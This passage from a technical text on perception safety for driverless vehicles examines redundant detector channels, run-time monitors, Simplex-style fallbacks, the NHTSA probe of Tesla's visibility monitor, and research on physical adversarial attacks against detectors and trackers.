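The scheme fails only when at least two components are wrong. If the primary is wrong, the scheme fails when the guardian accepts its output or the fallback is also wrong. If the primary is right, the scheme fails when the guardian rejects its output and the fallback is wrong. The failure probability is therefore the same as for a two-of-three vote, one in 3,400 with independent errors of 1 per cent and one in 200 with the hard encounters. A guardian that uses the same camera images and training data as the primary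 will probably accept many of the primary's mistakes.

### Six camera channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues calculated that a camera-only obstacle detector could be safe enough for a driverless freight train at speeds up to 120 km/h. They set the limit for missed obstacles at $10^{-7}$ per hour, the rate associated with safety integrity level 3, which is the second strictest of the four levels in railway standards.

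Gleirscher and colleagues' detector has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing. The train brakes if any of the six channels reports an obstacle. They call these arrangements "two out of two" and "three out of three", because all channels have to agree that the track is clear. Other engineers often use the same names for systems that act only if all channels report a danger.

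The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. If the two channels in a module are independent, the module misses $0.04^2 = 0.0016$ of them. The train is assumed to meet an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, so one module would fail at a rate of $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour, more than 1,000 times the limit. (The paper gives $6 \times 10^{-5}$, which does not match its own inputs.) With three independent modules, the rate is

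$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 = 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

This is about 290 times better than required, but it depends almost entirely on the channels' errors being independent. If a small share of obstacles are of a kind that all six channels always miss, the combined system will always miss them too.

| Obstacles that every channel misses | Missed obstacles per hour | Compared with the limit |
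|---|---|---|
| none | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/290 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ | just within it |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 83 times |

A calculation using a beta-factor, the share of a module's misses that are common to all three modules, leads to the same conclusion. The share would have to be below one in 1,000 to stay within the limit. Even 1 per cent, which is at the favourable end of the usual range for hardware, would exceed the limit by a factor of about 13.

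Gleirscher and colleagues give two reasons to expect the two channels within a module to be independent. First, the channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring, which is good evidence against shared hardware faults. Second, although fog, snow and sandstorms can affect both cameras, the authors expect at least one channel to recognise the degraded images and stop the train. This is plausible for thick fog that leaves the image blank, but less convincing for light fog that hides a distant obstacle while leaving the rails visible.

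Both channels might still interpret images in a similar way. Gleirscher and colleagues propose finding the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, then using a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels are independent. They report no results from this test. Even a favourable result would be weak evidence that the channels' errors are independent, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same obstacle. When Gottschalk and colleagues applied chi-squared tests directly to the errors of their paired networks, they rejected independence for every pair.

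A direct test would count the obstacles that all six channels miss. To meet the limit, such a joint miss can happen at most once in about 830,000 encounters. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss. At two encounters a day, it would take a single train more than 3,400 years, so a developer would have to use a large fleet, staged obstacles or simulation.

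Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the existing railway standard accepts this kind of redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. They would instead certify the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products that allows for errors caused by imperfect machine learning. They also suggest adding radar and lidar, which would make the channels' independence easier to defend than it is when all six use cameras.

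*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes another railway project, safe.trAIn, which developed a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. The project found ways to address many of the concerns it listed, such as inaccurate labels and overfitting, but it could not show that it had dealt with unreliability in rare and unusual cases. Redundant channels are also most likely to fail together in those cases.

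## Run-time monitors and fallback

A run-time monitor recognises situations in which the detector is probably missing something, so that the vehicle can switch to a fallback such as slowing down or stopping. Unlike a redundant channel, it does not have to find the object itself.

### What a monitor can watch

Ferreira and colleagues classify monitors that are separate from the network by whether they examine its input, its internal activity or its output.

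Input monitors check for degraded or unfamiliar images. Cima and colleagues suggest simple measures of degradation, such as average brightness, contrast (how much the pixel values vary) and entropy (roughly, how much texture the image contains). A monitor can calculate these for separate parts of the image, which helps when low sun washes out only one corner. It should measure the image before any automatic correction, because a dark image that software has brightened to a standard level will pass a brightness check but may still lack the detail the detector needs.

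Unfamiliar images are harder to detect. One method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and then rebuild them. If it rebuilds an image badly, the image is probably unlike those it was trained on. However, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and nobody can precisely describe which combinations look like a normal road. Such tests therefore provide statistical evidence rather than a definite answer.

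Unfamiliarity is also different from error. A detector may recognise a bright pink lorry even if it has never seen one, and may miss a half-hidden pedestrian in an ordinary street. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs.

The detector's confidence scores are a poor way to monitor for missed objects, because a missed object may have no box and therefore no score. The numbers the network computes between input and output may contain more information. Engineers can train a second model to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany errors.

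Consistency checks compare outputs across frames and sensors. A car that vanishes from the middle of a lane suggests an error, as does a cluster of lidar points where the camera's detector reports an empty road. These checks can work even when the image looks normal and the confidence scores are high, but they cannot catch a missed object if no sensor showed any sign of it in any frame.

### Catching missed objects in lidar data

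In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor of internal activity on CenterPoint, the lidar detector that Zhu and Feng used in their traffic simulations. They left the detector unchanged. Each learned feature in CenterPoint produces a grid of values covering the area around the car. TRIM reduces each grid to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A small second network uses these summaries from several successive frames to estimate the probability that CenterPoint has missed something in the latest frame.

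A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide in front of the car. The test used 150 scenes from nuScenes with 6,019 labelled frames, and 918 of these (15.25 per cent) were errors.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen error frame a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good frame. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. AUROC rose from 0.686 to 0.704 when the monitor used four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, instead of one. With the alarm threshold set to catch 95 per cent of error frames, the share of good frames that triggered an alarm fell from 81.8 to 75.9 per cent.

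The next table converts the four-frame results to 1,000 frames, about 152 of which contain a miss.

| Share of error frames caught | Error frames caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 203 | 27% |
| 80% | 122 | 425 | 22% |
| 90% | 137 | 544 | 20% |
| 95% | 145 | 643 | 18% |

At the 95 per cent setting, an alarm gives the planner very little information, raising the probability of an error only from 15 to 18 per cent. Silence is more informative because it lowers the probability to about 4 per cent. But the monitor is silent in only 212 of the 1,000 frames, so a car that slowed down at every alarm would drive slowly almost four-fifths of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore do not recommend TRIM as a safety mechanism by itself. They present it as an additional signal that needs little computation, since the second network takes only 0.159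 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor.

In a related test, a version of TRIM predicted errors half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones, with AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.692 respectively. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly reflect persistent errors, because a monitor that detects a miss lasting at least half a second has also predicted the later error.

One monitor raised an alarm when CenterPoint's highest confidence score for any object in the frame was low. It did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues think it failed because frames with errors tend to contain more objects. Suppose each detected object has a 30 per cent chance of scoring above 0.9. At least one will do so in 51 per cent of frames with two objects and 97 per cent of frames with ten. The detector also has more opportunities to miss an object in a frame with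 ten. A low maximum score therefore tends to indicate a nearly empty road, where misses are rare.

The same explanation may account for some of TRIM's advantage over guessing. Its inputs probably also reflect how crowded the scene is, so it may partly be recognising busy streets. The study did not compare TRIM with a monitor that simply counts detected objects.

### Safety gained and availability lost

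A monitor that always raises an alarm catches every error, and the vehicle never goes anywhere. To measure both effects, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give each outcome a safety score $S$ and a mission score $M$, which measures progress with the task. They then define three averages over the test inputs:

$$\text{safety gain} = \overline{S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without}}}$$

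$$\text{residual hazard} = \overline{S_{\text{perfect perception}} - S_{\text{with monitor}}}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \overline{M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with monitor}}}$$

In the simplest version, an input scores zero for safety if the detector is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and zero for the mission if the detector is right and the monitor raises an alarm. All other inputs score one. By this measure, TRIM at the 95 per cent setting has a safety gain of 0.145, a residual hazard of 0.008 and an availability cost of 0.643.

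Salvi and colleagues used the simple version to test a monitor made of fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. The rules use the weather, the type of street, the time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. Training sorted these conditions into ten groups, and the rules classed two of them as unreliable for the camera detector. Engineers can read the rules, unlike TRIM's second network. Salvi and colleagues used the rules to exclude the two unreliable groups from the operational design domain, then tested the monitor on images from the remaining conditions.

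| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

The fuzzy monitor had the smallest safety gain, although Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that it increased safety more than other monitors do. It caught about 4 per cent of the images with errors. It reduced availability only slightly, mostly because it rarely raised an alarm, although it also caught slightly more errors per false alarm than the others. Salvi and colleagues argue that little safety was left to gain because they had already removed the unreliable conditions, but the detector still made errors in about 40 per cent of the remaining images.

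In a separate count, they included only the misses that would endanger the car in the stopped-car example. The fuzzy monitor caught none of these dozen or so misses. A neural network caught most of them but raised false alarms on 77 per cent of images. A dozen cases are too few to rank the monitors. The rows of the table are also not strictly comparable. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the total varies from 0.40 to 0.47.

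The simple scores are based on the assumption that every alarm makes the vehicle safe. Guerin and colleagues designed the general version partly because this assumption is often false. If the fallback is to brake hard on a motorway, a false alarm should reduce the safety score as well as the mission score.

### Switching to something simpler

A monitor needs a fallback that still works when perception fails. In a doer/checker design, a complex component (the doer) proposes actions, and a much simpler one (the checker) blocks any that break a safety rule. The combination causes harm only if the doer proposes a dangerous action and the checker accepts it. Engineers can concentrate their most rigorous development on the checker, which is small enough to analyse.

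Simplex is a closely related architecture from control engineering. It pairs a high-performance controller, which may be unreliable, with a plainer controller that engineers have verified thoroughly. Switching between them takes four steps:

1. The high-performance controller drives the vehicle.
2. A monitor checks continuously whether the vehicle is still in a state from which the verified controller could keep it safe.
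3. If the vehicle is about to leave those states, a switch disconnects the high-performance controller.
4. The verified controller takes over, for example by braking.

The monitor has to switch to the verified controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. For example, if a car needs 20 m to stop, emergency braking that starts 5 m from an obstacle will not prevent a collision.

Simplex was designed to protect against bad control decisions. It gives no protection against a missed pedestrian if the monitor and the planner rely on the same detector, because neither will detect the person. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector. The ordinary driving software, including its neural networks, plans the journey, while a conventional geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering separates lidar points on obstacles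 from those on the ground and groups the obstacle points. If it finds an obstacle that the neural network missed and the car could hit, the safety layer takes corrective action.

The algorithm can be simple because avoiding a collision requires less information than driving does. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a car can avoid obstacles if it knows the total space they occupy, without knowing what they are or where one ends and the next begins. Height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass underneath. Depth Clustering processes 169,600 lidar points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small onboard computer.

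The conventional algorithm also has limits that engineers can derive. In a simplified example, Bansal and colleagues suppose that it always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge ax + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the lidar. Suppose $a$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.1 m. The algorithm then detects everything at least 0.5 m tall within 40 m. If the brakes take half a second to act and slow the car at 6 m/s², it can stop within 40 m from up to 69 km/h. To protect against obstacles only 0.3 m tall, which the algorithm detects within 20 m, the car would have to stay below 46 km/h.

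This approach replaces a miss rate with a speed limit. Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation by introducing missed obstacles, and report that it responded predictably and deterministically. The guarantee holds only under stated constraints. A geometric algorithm cannot find an object that returns no laser light, such as the black car surfaces that caused problems for Motro and Ghosh's detector. Ignoring an object's type also makes the car more cautious than necessary. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. Stopping for everything the laser detected would make the car much less useful.

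### How quickly the system must react

A monitor has to recognise a failure early enough for the fallback to finish. Suppose perception fails when the car is at distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle, travelling at speed $v$. If the fallback takes $t_{\text{switch}}$ to start and then brakes at $a$, the time available to notice the failure is

$$t_{\text{notice}} = \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v} - t_{\text{switch}}$$

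The table applies this to a failure 80 m from a stopped vehicle.

| Speed | Fallback | Time to start | Braking distance | Time left to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | brake at 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 33 m | 1.8 s |
| 72 km/h | brake at 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | 67 m | 0.2 s |
| 72 km/h | driver reacts, brakes at 6 m/s² | 3 s | 33 m | none (0.7 s too late) |
| 54 km/h | brake at 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 19 m | 3.6 s |
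| 54 km/h | driver reacts, brakes at 6 m/s² | 3 s | 19 m | 1.1 s |

At 72 km/h, a monitor that takes one second to raise an alarm leaves enough time for hard braking, but not for a gentle stop or for an inattentive driver to respond. At 54 km/h, an inattentive driver also has enough time to respond. Slowing down is therefore a useful fallback when the monitor detects only weak signs of an error. If the alarm is false, the trip takes somewhat longer, and if perception gets worse, more fallbacks are available.

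Errors that last a frame or two rarely need a monitor, because the confirmation rule and the tracker absorb them. But a monitor has to detect a persistent error before it causes a crash. In the stopped-car example, the tracker drops the car after nine missed frames and five more can cause a crash, which leaves less than 1.4 seconds in the worst case. The TRIM study used two frames a second. At that rate, waiting for three alarms in a row would take between 1 and 1.5 seconds, and might use up all the available time.

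Monitors that detect the cause of an error can react earlier. Fog or a dirty lens often degrades the image long before a pedestrian comes into range, so the car can slow down before then. A monitor that relies on inconsistent detections may not react until the pedestrian is close.

Few monitors are reliable enough to make up for many persistent errors. The sign detector that always misses 1 per cent of signs has $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ left in its budget for those misses, so a monitor would have to catch at least 98.5 per cent of them within the 12-frame window. At a detection rate of 99 per cent, every version of TRIM raised alarms on more than nine in ten good frames.

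If slowing down is not enough, the vehicle makes a minimal-risk stop, which means stopping wherever it poses the least danger. The easiest place is its own lane. A hard shoulder is usually safer, but to reach it the vehicle has to find the lane edge and check for other traffic, using either the perception it can no longer rely on or a separate channel. Even a stop in lane from 100 km/h takes about nine seconds and 129 m at a braking rate of 3 m/s².

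Monitors that can trigger such a stop need an extremely low false-alarm rate. At ten frames a second, even one false alarm per million frames would cause a needless stop about every 28 hours of driving.

### Tesla's warning about blinded cameras

A US investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), shows why the timing of an alarm matters. FSD navigates using only cameras, and the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a monitor meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

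The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

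Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more incidents for review. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026).

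Nine crashes do not show how often the monitor fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times it worked. The regulator also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for much of the missing evidence, including how often the monitor was right and wrong, and the alarm thresholds that Tesla chose. It also asks how long each step in the time budget takes: from the view becoming obscured to the system recognising it, from recognition to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement.

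Even a monitor that works perfectly doesn't help a driver who doesn't notice its alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more. In August 2026, it gave Tesla until 23 September to answer. The investigation was still open at that point, and NHTSA had not ruled that the monitor was defective.

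### When the monitor is as complex as the detector

Cima and colleagues, writing for EASA and Daedalean, doubt that engineers can generally make an unreliable network safe by putting a monitor around it. They discuss ASTM F3269-17, a drone standard that arranges a complex function, monitor, switch and recovery function in the same way as Simplex. EASA does not accept the standard as a way to comply with its rules.

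One of their objections is that recognising an unsafe situation may be as hard as the original task. For example, to flag an aircraft that a traffic detector has missed, a monitor has to find that aircraft. If the monitor has to be that complex, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by adding the complexity to the detector instead.

The recovery function can be just as difficult. A car or a taxiing aircraft can brake to a standstill with fairly simple equipment, but standing still may be dangerous on a motorway or a runway. An aircraft in flight can't stop at all. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the cars may not have been making a fallback stop, but the crashes show the danger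 of standing still in moving traffic.

Switching can also create hazards that neither controller has on its own. If an alarm flickers, the vehicle might alternate between braking and accelerating. Even a perfect monitor doesn't make the detector fail less often, so if failures are frequent, the vehicle will keep stopping and won't do its job.

These arguments are strongest against using a monitor as a reason to develop the network less carefully. Cima and colleagues still regard a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs as essential. They would develop the network, its tracker and that monitor together to a high standard, and would keep to that standard even when the system has a recovery function.

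They also describe a system where the architecture can work, which steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Its monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, or if a conventional vision algorithm disagrees strongly with the neural network. An autoencoder also checks for unfamiliar images, but the system's designers do not rely on it for safety. The monitor is simpler than the network it checks because measuring the aircraft's position is much easier than recognising a painted line in every kind of light.

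### A guard that might be perfect

Simple guards also have a statistical advantage. Two fallible channels tend to fail on the same hard encounters, so engineers cannot multiply their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a product that they can use. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults. Channel B is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may have none, in which case it will never fail. If either channel can bring the system to safety, then

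$$\Pr(\text{system fails}) \le \Pr(\text{A fails}) \times \Pr(\text{B is not perfect})$$

This bound rests on the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The multiplication is valid because whether B is perfect was settled when engineers built it and does not depend on the encounter. A pedestrian in dark clothes may make A more likely to fail but cannot change whether B's program is correct.

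Suppose a detector fails in 1 per cent of encounters and engineers are 99 per cent sure that its guard is perfect. The bound is then $0.01 \times 0.01$, or one failure in 10,000 encounters, even if some encounters are hard for both the detector and the guard. In the earlier example, two ordinary channels each failed in 1 per cent of encounters, and the hard encounters raised their joint failure rate to one in 400.

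The 99 per cent figure is a judgement based on evidence such as proofs and reviews, and engineers cannot measure it by counting failures. The two probabilities are also uncertain, and their uncertainties may be correlated. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a more conservative bound. They also extend the analysis to monitors that act when they should not, since a monitor that never misses a danger can still cause needless stops.

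The difficult part for perception is defining "perfect". Engineers might prove that a lidar algorithm finds every obstacle that meets the height condition above, but the proof would not cover a low object that fails the condition or a surface that returns no light. Such cases can recur from one encounter to the next, and they need their own share of the safety budget.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for placing as little trust as possible in learned components and guarding them with simpler ones, some of them conventionally engineered. They concede that a guard for a driverless car often needs machine learning to perceive other road users. In those cases they recommend using several diverse layers of defence and dividing the operating conditions into small domains that are easier to assure.

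Whether a simple guard exists depends on the hazard. A lidar can check for a solid obstacle without a neural network. No simple image check can reveal whether a detector has missed a "No Entry" sign, but an airport map and satellite positioning could show that the aircraft is approaching one. This would also work for a faded sign that the camera never recognises, as long as someone keeps the map up to date.

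## Deliberate interference

The miss rate of a vehicle's detector depends on the images it receives. In ordinary use, weather, traffic and chance determine those images, but someone who wants the detector to fail can place an altered object where the vehicle will pass, and the measured miss rate then no longer applies.

An altered object also stays altered across frames and aircraft, so the attacker chooses how long the error persists. Suppose an airport has 40 "No Entry" signs that aircraft encounter equally often, and an attacker alters one so that the detector always misses it. One encounter in 40 then fails. That failure rate is 125 times the sign detector's budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, however well the detector did in testing.

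### How many frames an attacker has to affect

Most research on such attacks reports how often they fool a detector in a single frame, but a tracker makes the attacker's task harder. In *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (2020), Jia, Lu and colleagues studied a common type of tracker working at 30 frames a second. With settings from earlier research, it starts tracking an object after six frames with detections and stops after 60 frames without any. To erase a tracked object, an attacker has to hide it for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds. They concluded that the attack would have to succeed in more than 98 per cent of frames, which no published attack had achieved.

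The 98 per cent figure applies only if the remaining detections are spread out. Suppose a car approaches an altered object for six seconds, and the detector misses the object for two seconds in a row but detects it otherwise. The tracker drops the object, although the detector missed it in only a third of the frames.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how altered stop signs affect a whole vehicle. They filmed the signs outdoors, measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance, and applied those rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controls. The most effective published design hid the sign in 71 per cent of frames, but none of the designs made the car run past the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The detectors usually found the signs again at closer range, before the car had to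 brake.

Even the 71 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the detector tested, an old one called YOLO v2, missed an unaltered stop sign 66 per cent of the time over the same distances. It never recognised the unaltered sign from more than 20 m away.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the alterations to work at the distances where the car has to decide whether to brake.

| Detector and design | Missed, all distances | Missed, critical distances | Runs in which the car passed the stop line |
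|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, published | 71% | 33% | 0% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v2, redesigned | 88% | 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3, published | 53% | 34% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| YOLO v3, redesigned | 70% | 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5, published | 41% | 27% | 0% at 30 and 35 mph |
| YOLO v5, redesigned | 62% | 57% | 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Averaged over all distances, the published design for YOLO v2 and the redesigned one for YOLO v3 hid the sign about equally often, at 71 and 70 per cent. The YOLO v2 design had no effect on the car, while the YOLO v3 design made it drive past the line in up to 100 per cent of runs. This average is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

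The reassuring result for published designs also applies only to stop signs. When Wang and colleagues simulated a pedestrian wearing an altered shirt, a published design caused collisions in 7 per cent of runs at 25 mph and 80 per cent at 35 mph, averaged over three detectors. Slowing down helped much less against their own design, which still caused collisions in 57 per cent of runs at 25 mph. In the stop-sign test at 35 mph, braking harder, at 6 m/s² instead of 3.4 m/s², eliminated violations from the published design, but the redesigned sign still caused them in at least 90 per cent of runs.

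The simulation may also have been too favourable to the car, because it drew misses at random in each frame. In one of the study's settings, the tracker drops an object after six misses in a row. If the detector misses a sign in half of 12 frames, this tracker loses the sign about one time in 16 when the misses fall at random, but every time when they are consecutive.

### When a tracker prolongs the disturbance

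Tracking can also prolong the effects of a short attack. Jia and colleagues found that giving the tracker a false heading for an object took far fewer frames than erasing the object. After the attack ends, the tracker can keep following the false path for up to 60 frames, because it waits that long before deleting a track. It also needs six frames to create a new track for the real object.

On 20 clips of recorded driving, the attack needed two or three disturbed frames on average. With three, it succeeded almost every time, while simply hiding the object for three frames worked at most 25 per cent of the time. Three frames last a tenth of a second, but the false track can last two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m.

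Shortening the tracker's memory limits how long a false track can last but makes real objects easier to erase. It also does little to prevent the initial deception. In the 2019 preprint of the same study, attackers still needed only two or three frames to mislead a tracker that deleted tracks after five.

The researchers altered recorded video and did not simulate a vehicle's response, so the results do not show how often such an attack would cause a crash. The three disturbed frames and the six needed to create a new track last 0.3 seconds in total. The shortest interruption that caused a crash in the stopped-car example was 0.48 seconds, so a single disturbance would probably not cause that crash, although repeated ones might. The false track is also dangerous because it could make the car brake hard for a vehicle that seems to be cutting in.

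Two studies from 2026 suggest that newer trackers do not solve the problem. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared four trackers on simulated camera images that were disturbed in every frame. With YOLO v3 as the detector, the trackers' scores on HOTA, the combined measure of detection and identity, fell from 53–56 per cent to 15–17 per cent. With YOLO v4, they fell to 25–27 per cent. The worst case produced almost nine errors for every real object, most of them false detections. A tracker can discard false objects that appear briefly, but these kept appearing.

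One fixed disturbance applied to all frames did less damage. Many of the false objects it produced had labels such as "bird" or "chair", which a system that tracks only vehicles can ignore. Both detectors are several years old. The study did not include a planner, so it measures the loss of tracking quality rather than the danger to a car.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) examines trackers that carry learned information about each object from one frame to the next. Noise that hardly affected detection could still corrupt this information, and the damage was greater in crowded scenes, where trackers rely on the information most.

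### Cars that remember signs

Some production cars keep signs in memory for much longer than ordinary tracking, which typically keeps an object for less than three seconds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They displayed a sign in front of each car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

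The researchers then tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from the cars, using alterations that had worked on research detectors. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration, three times each. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The alterations therefore succeeded in 6.7 per cent of tests, against an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers.

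Memory helps against a hidden sign because the car needs to recognise it only once. It has the opposite effect for a false sign, which the car also needs to recognise only once. Suppose an approach has $m$ periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in each period with probability $x$. If the periods are independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{sign stays hidden}) = x^m \qquad \Pr(\text{false sign accepted}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

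With five periods and $x = 0.5$, a real sign stays hidden 3 per cent of the time, while the car accepts a false one 97 per cent of the time.

But the periods are probably not independent when the same altered object is in view throughout. If an alteration either works in all five periods or fails in all five, both probabilities are 50 per cent. The true probabilities probably lie between 50 per cent and the formula's results, so the formula may overstate both the protection against hidden signs and the vulnerability to false ones.

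Memory also cannot fully explain the low success rate on production cars. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, which had the long memory. The one car without the long memory recognised the altered stop signs every time. Differences between the cars' detectors, which the manufacturers keep secret, probably mattered too.

The low test speed also made it easier for the cars to recognise the signs. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, so the last 50 m before a sign took 22 seconds. At 30 mph the same distance takes less than four seconds, which gives the car far fewer chances to recognise the sign. With only three runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63 per cent.

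False signs worked much better in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested images that most people did not take for real signs. Two commercial systems displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs, even though the researchers cleared the cars' memories between runs. An observer watched the display, so the result shows what the car recognised but not whether it would have braked. In a separate simulation, a car stopped needlessly in all ten runs.

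A designer could keep the memory but require more evidence before the car acts on a surprising sign. A 5 km/h limit on a motorway is implausible enough that the car should check it against a map or the speed of other traffic before braking. The car should respond more quickly to a stop sign at a junction, because ignoring a real one is more dangerous than stopping for a false one.

### One object that two sensors miss

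Combining a camera with a lidar protects against an attack that affects only one of them. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues tested whether a single object could defeat both. They altered the shape of ordinary objects such as traffic cones, because an object's shape affects both its image and the laser points it returns.

In simulation, a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none. Both sensors' detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the system had no correct detection to use. In the formulas for redundant channels, this is the case where the second channel shares all of the first channel's misses. A monitor that compares the two detectors would not raise an alarm, because they agree.

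The evidence from real sensors is less complete. In frames from a vehicle-mounted lidar, the lidar network detected an ordinary 75 cm cube in 84.8 per cent of 99 frames and an altered one in 0.9 per cent of 108. At that rate, a rule requiring six detections in 12 frames would almost never confirm the altered cube. The researchers tested the camera and lidar together only on a miniature road, where both missed a small altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. They also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the perception software.

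Other attacks have also affected systems that combine sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which interference with lidar compromised all eight perception algorithms, including some that also used a camera. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) found that placing the same object on different vehicles could hide them from detectors that combine camera and lidar. Training the detectors on such examples and reducing noise in their internal features made them significantly more resistant.

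A combined system may also depend much more on one sensor than the other. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in five systems that combine camera and radar. Strongly blurring the camera images lowered the average precision of the two object detectors from 47 to 35 and from 36 to 27, out of 100. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points lowered each score by less than 2.

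The small effect of losing radar data is partly a concern. If the detectors barely need the radar, it cannot make up for a blinded camera, and the system has little more than one channel for detecting objects. The loss of a quarter of the score may also understate the problem, because the researchers disturbed only the front camera's images, while the nuScenes score normally covers objects all around the car. Nearly all the strongest disturbances reduced the scores to about the same level, which could mean that the detectors had lost almost everything ahead.

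A different method of interpreting sensor data may therefore matter as much as a different sensor when redundancy is meant to protect against deliberate interference. The altered cube in Cao and colleagues' experiment was still a solid object in front of a lidar, but the neural network failed to recognise it. A geometric check like the one in Perception Simplex, which looks for any solid obstacle, might have found the cube. Under the illustrative height limit given earlier, it would detect an object 75 cm tall within 65 m. Cao and colleagues did not test such a check, and it would not help if an attacker interfered with the laser measurements.

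### A separate safety argument

Engineers should keep deliberate interference out of the random-failure calculation. That calculation requires the frequency of each kind of input, and attacks have no stable frequency. They may be absent for years and then become common within weeks of somebody publishing a method. If engineers assumed that one sign in a million would be altered, the final failure probability would look precise but rest on a guess.

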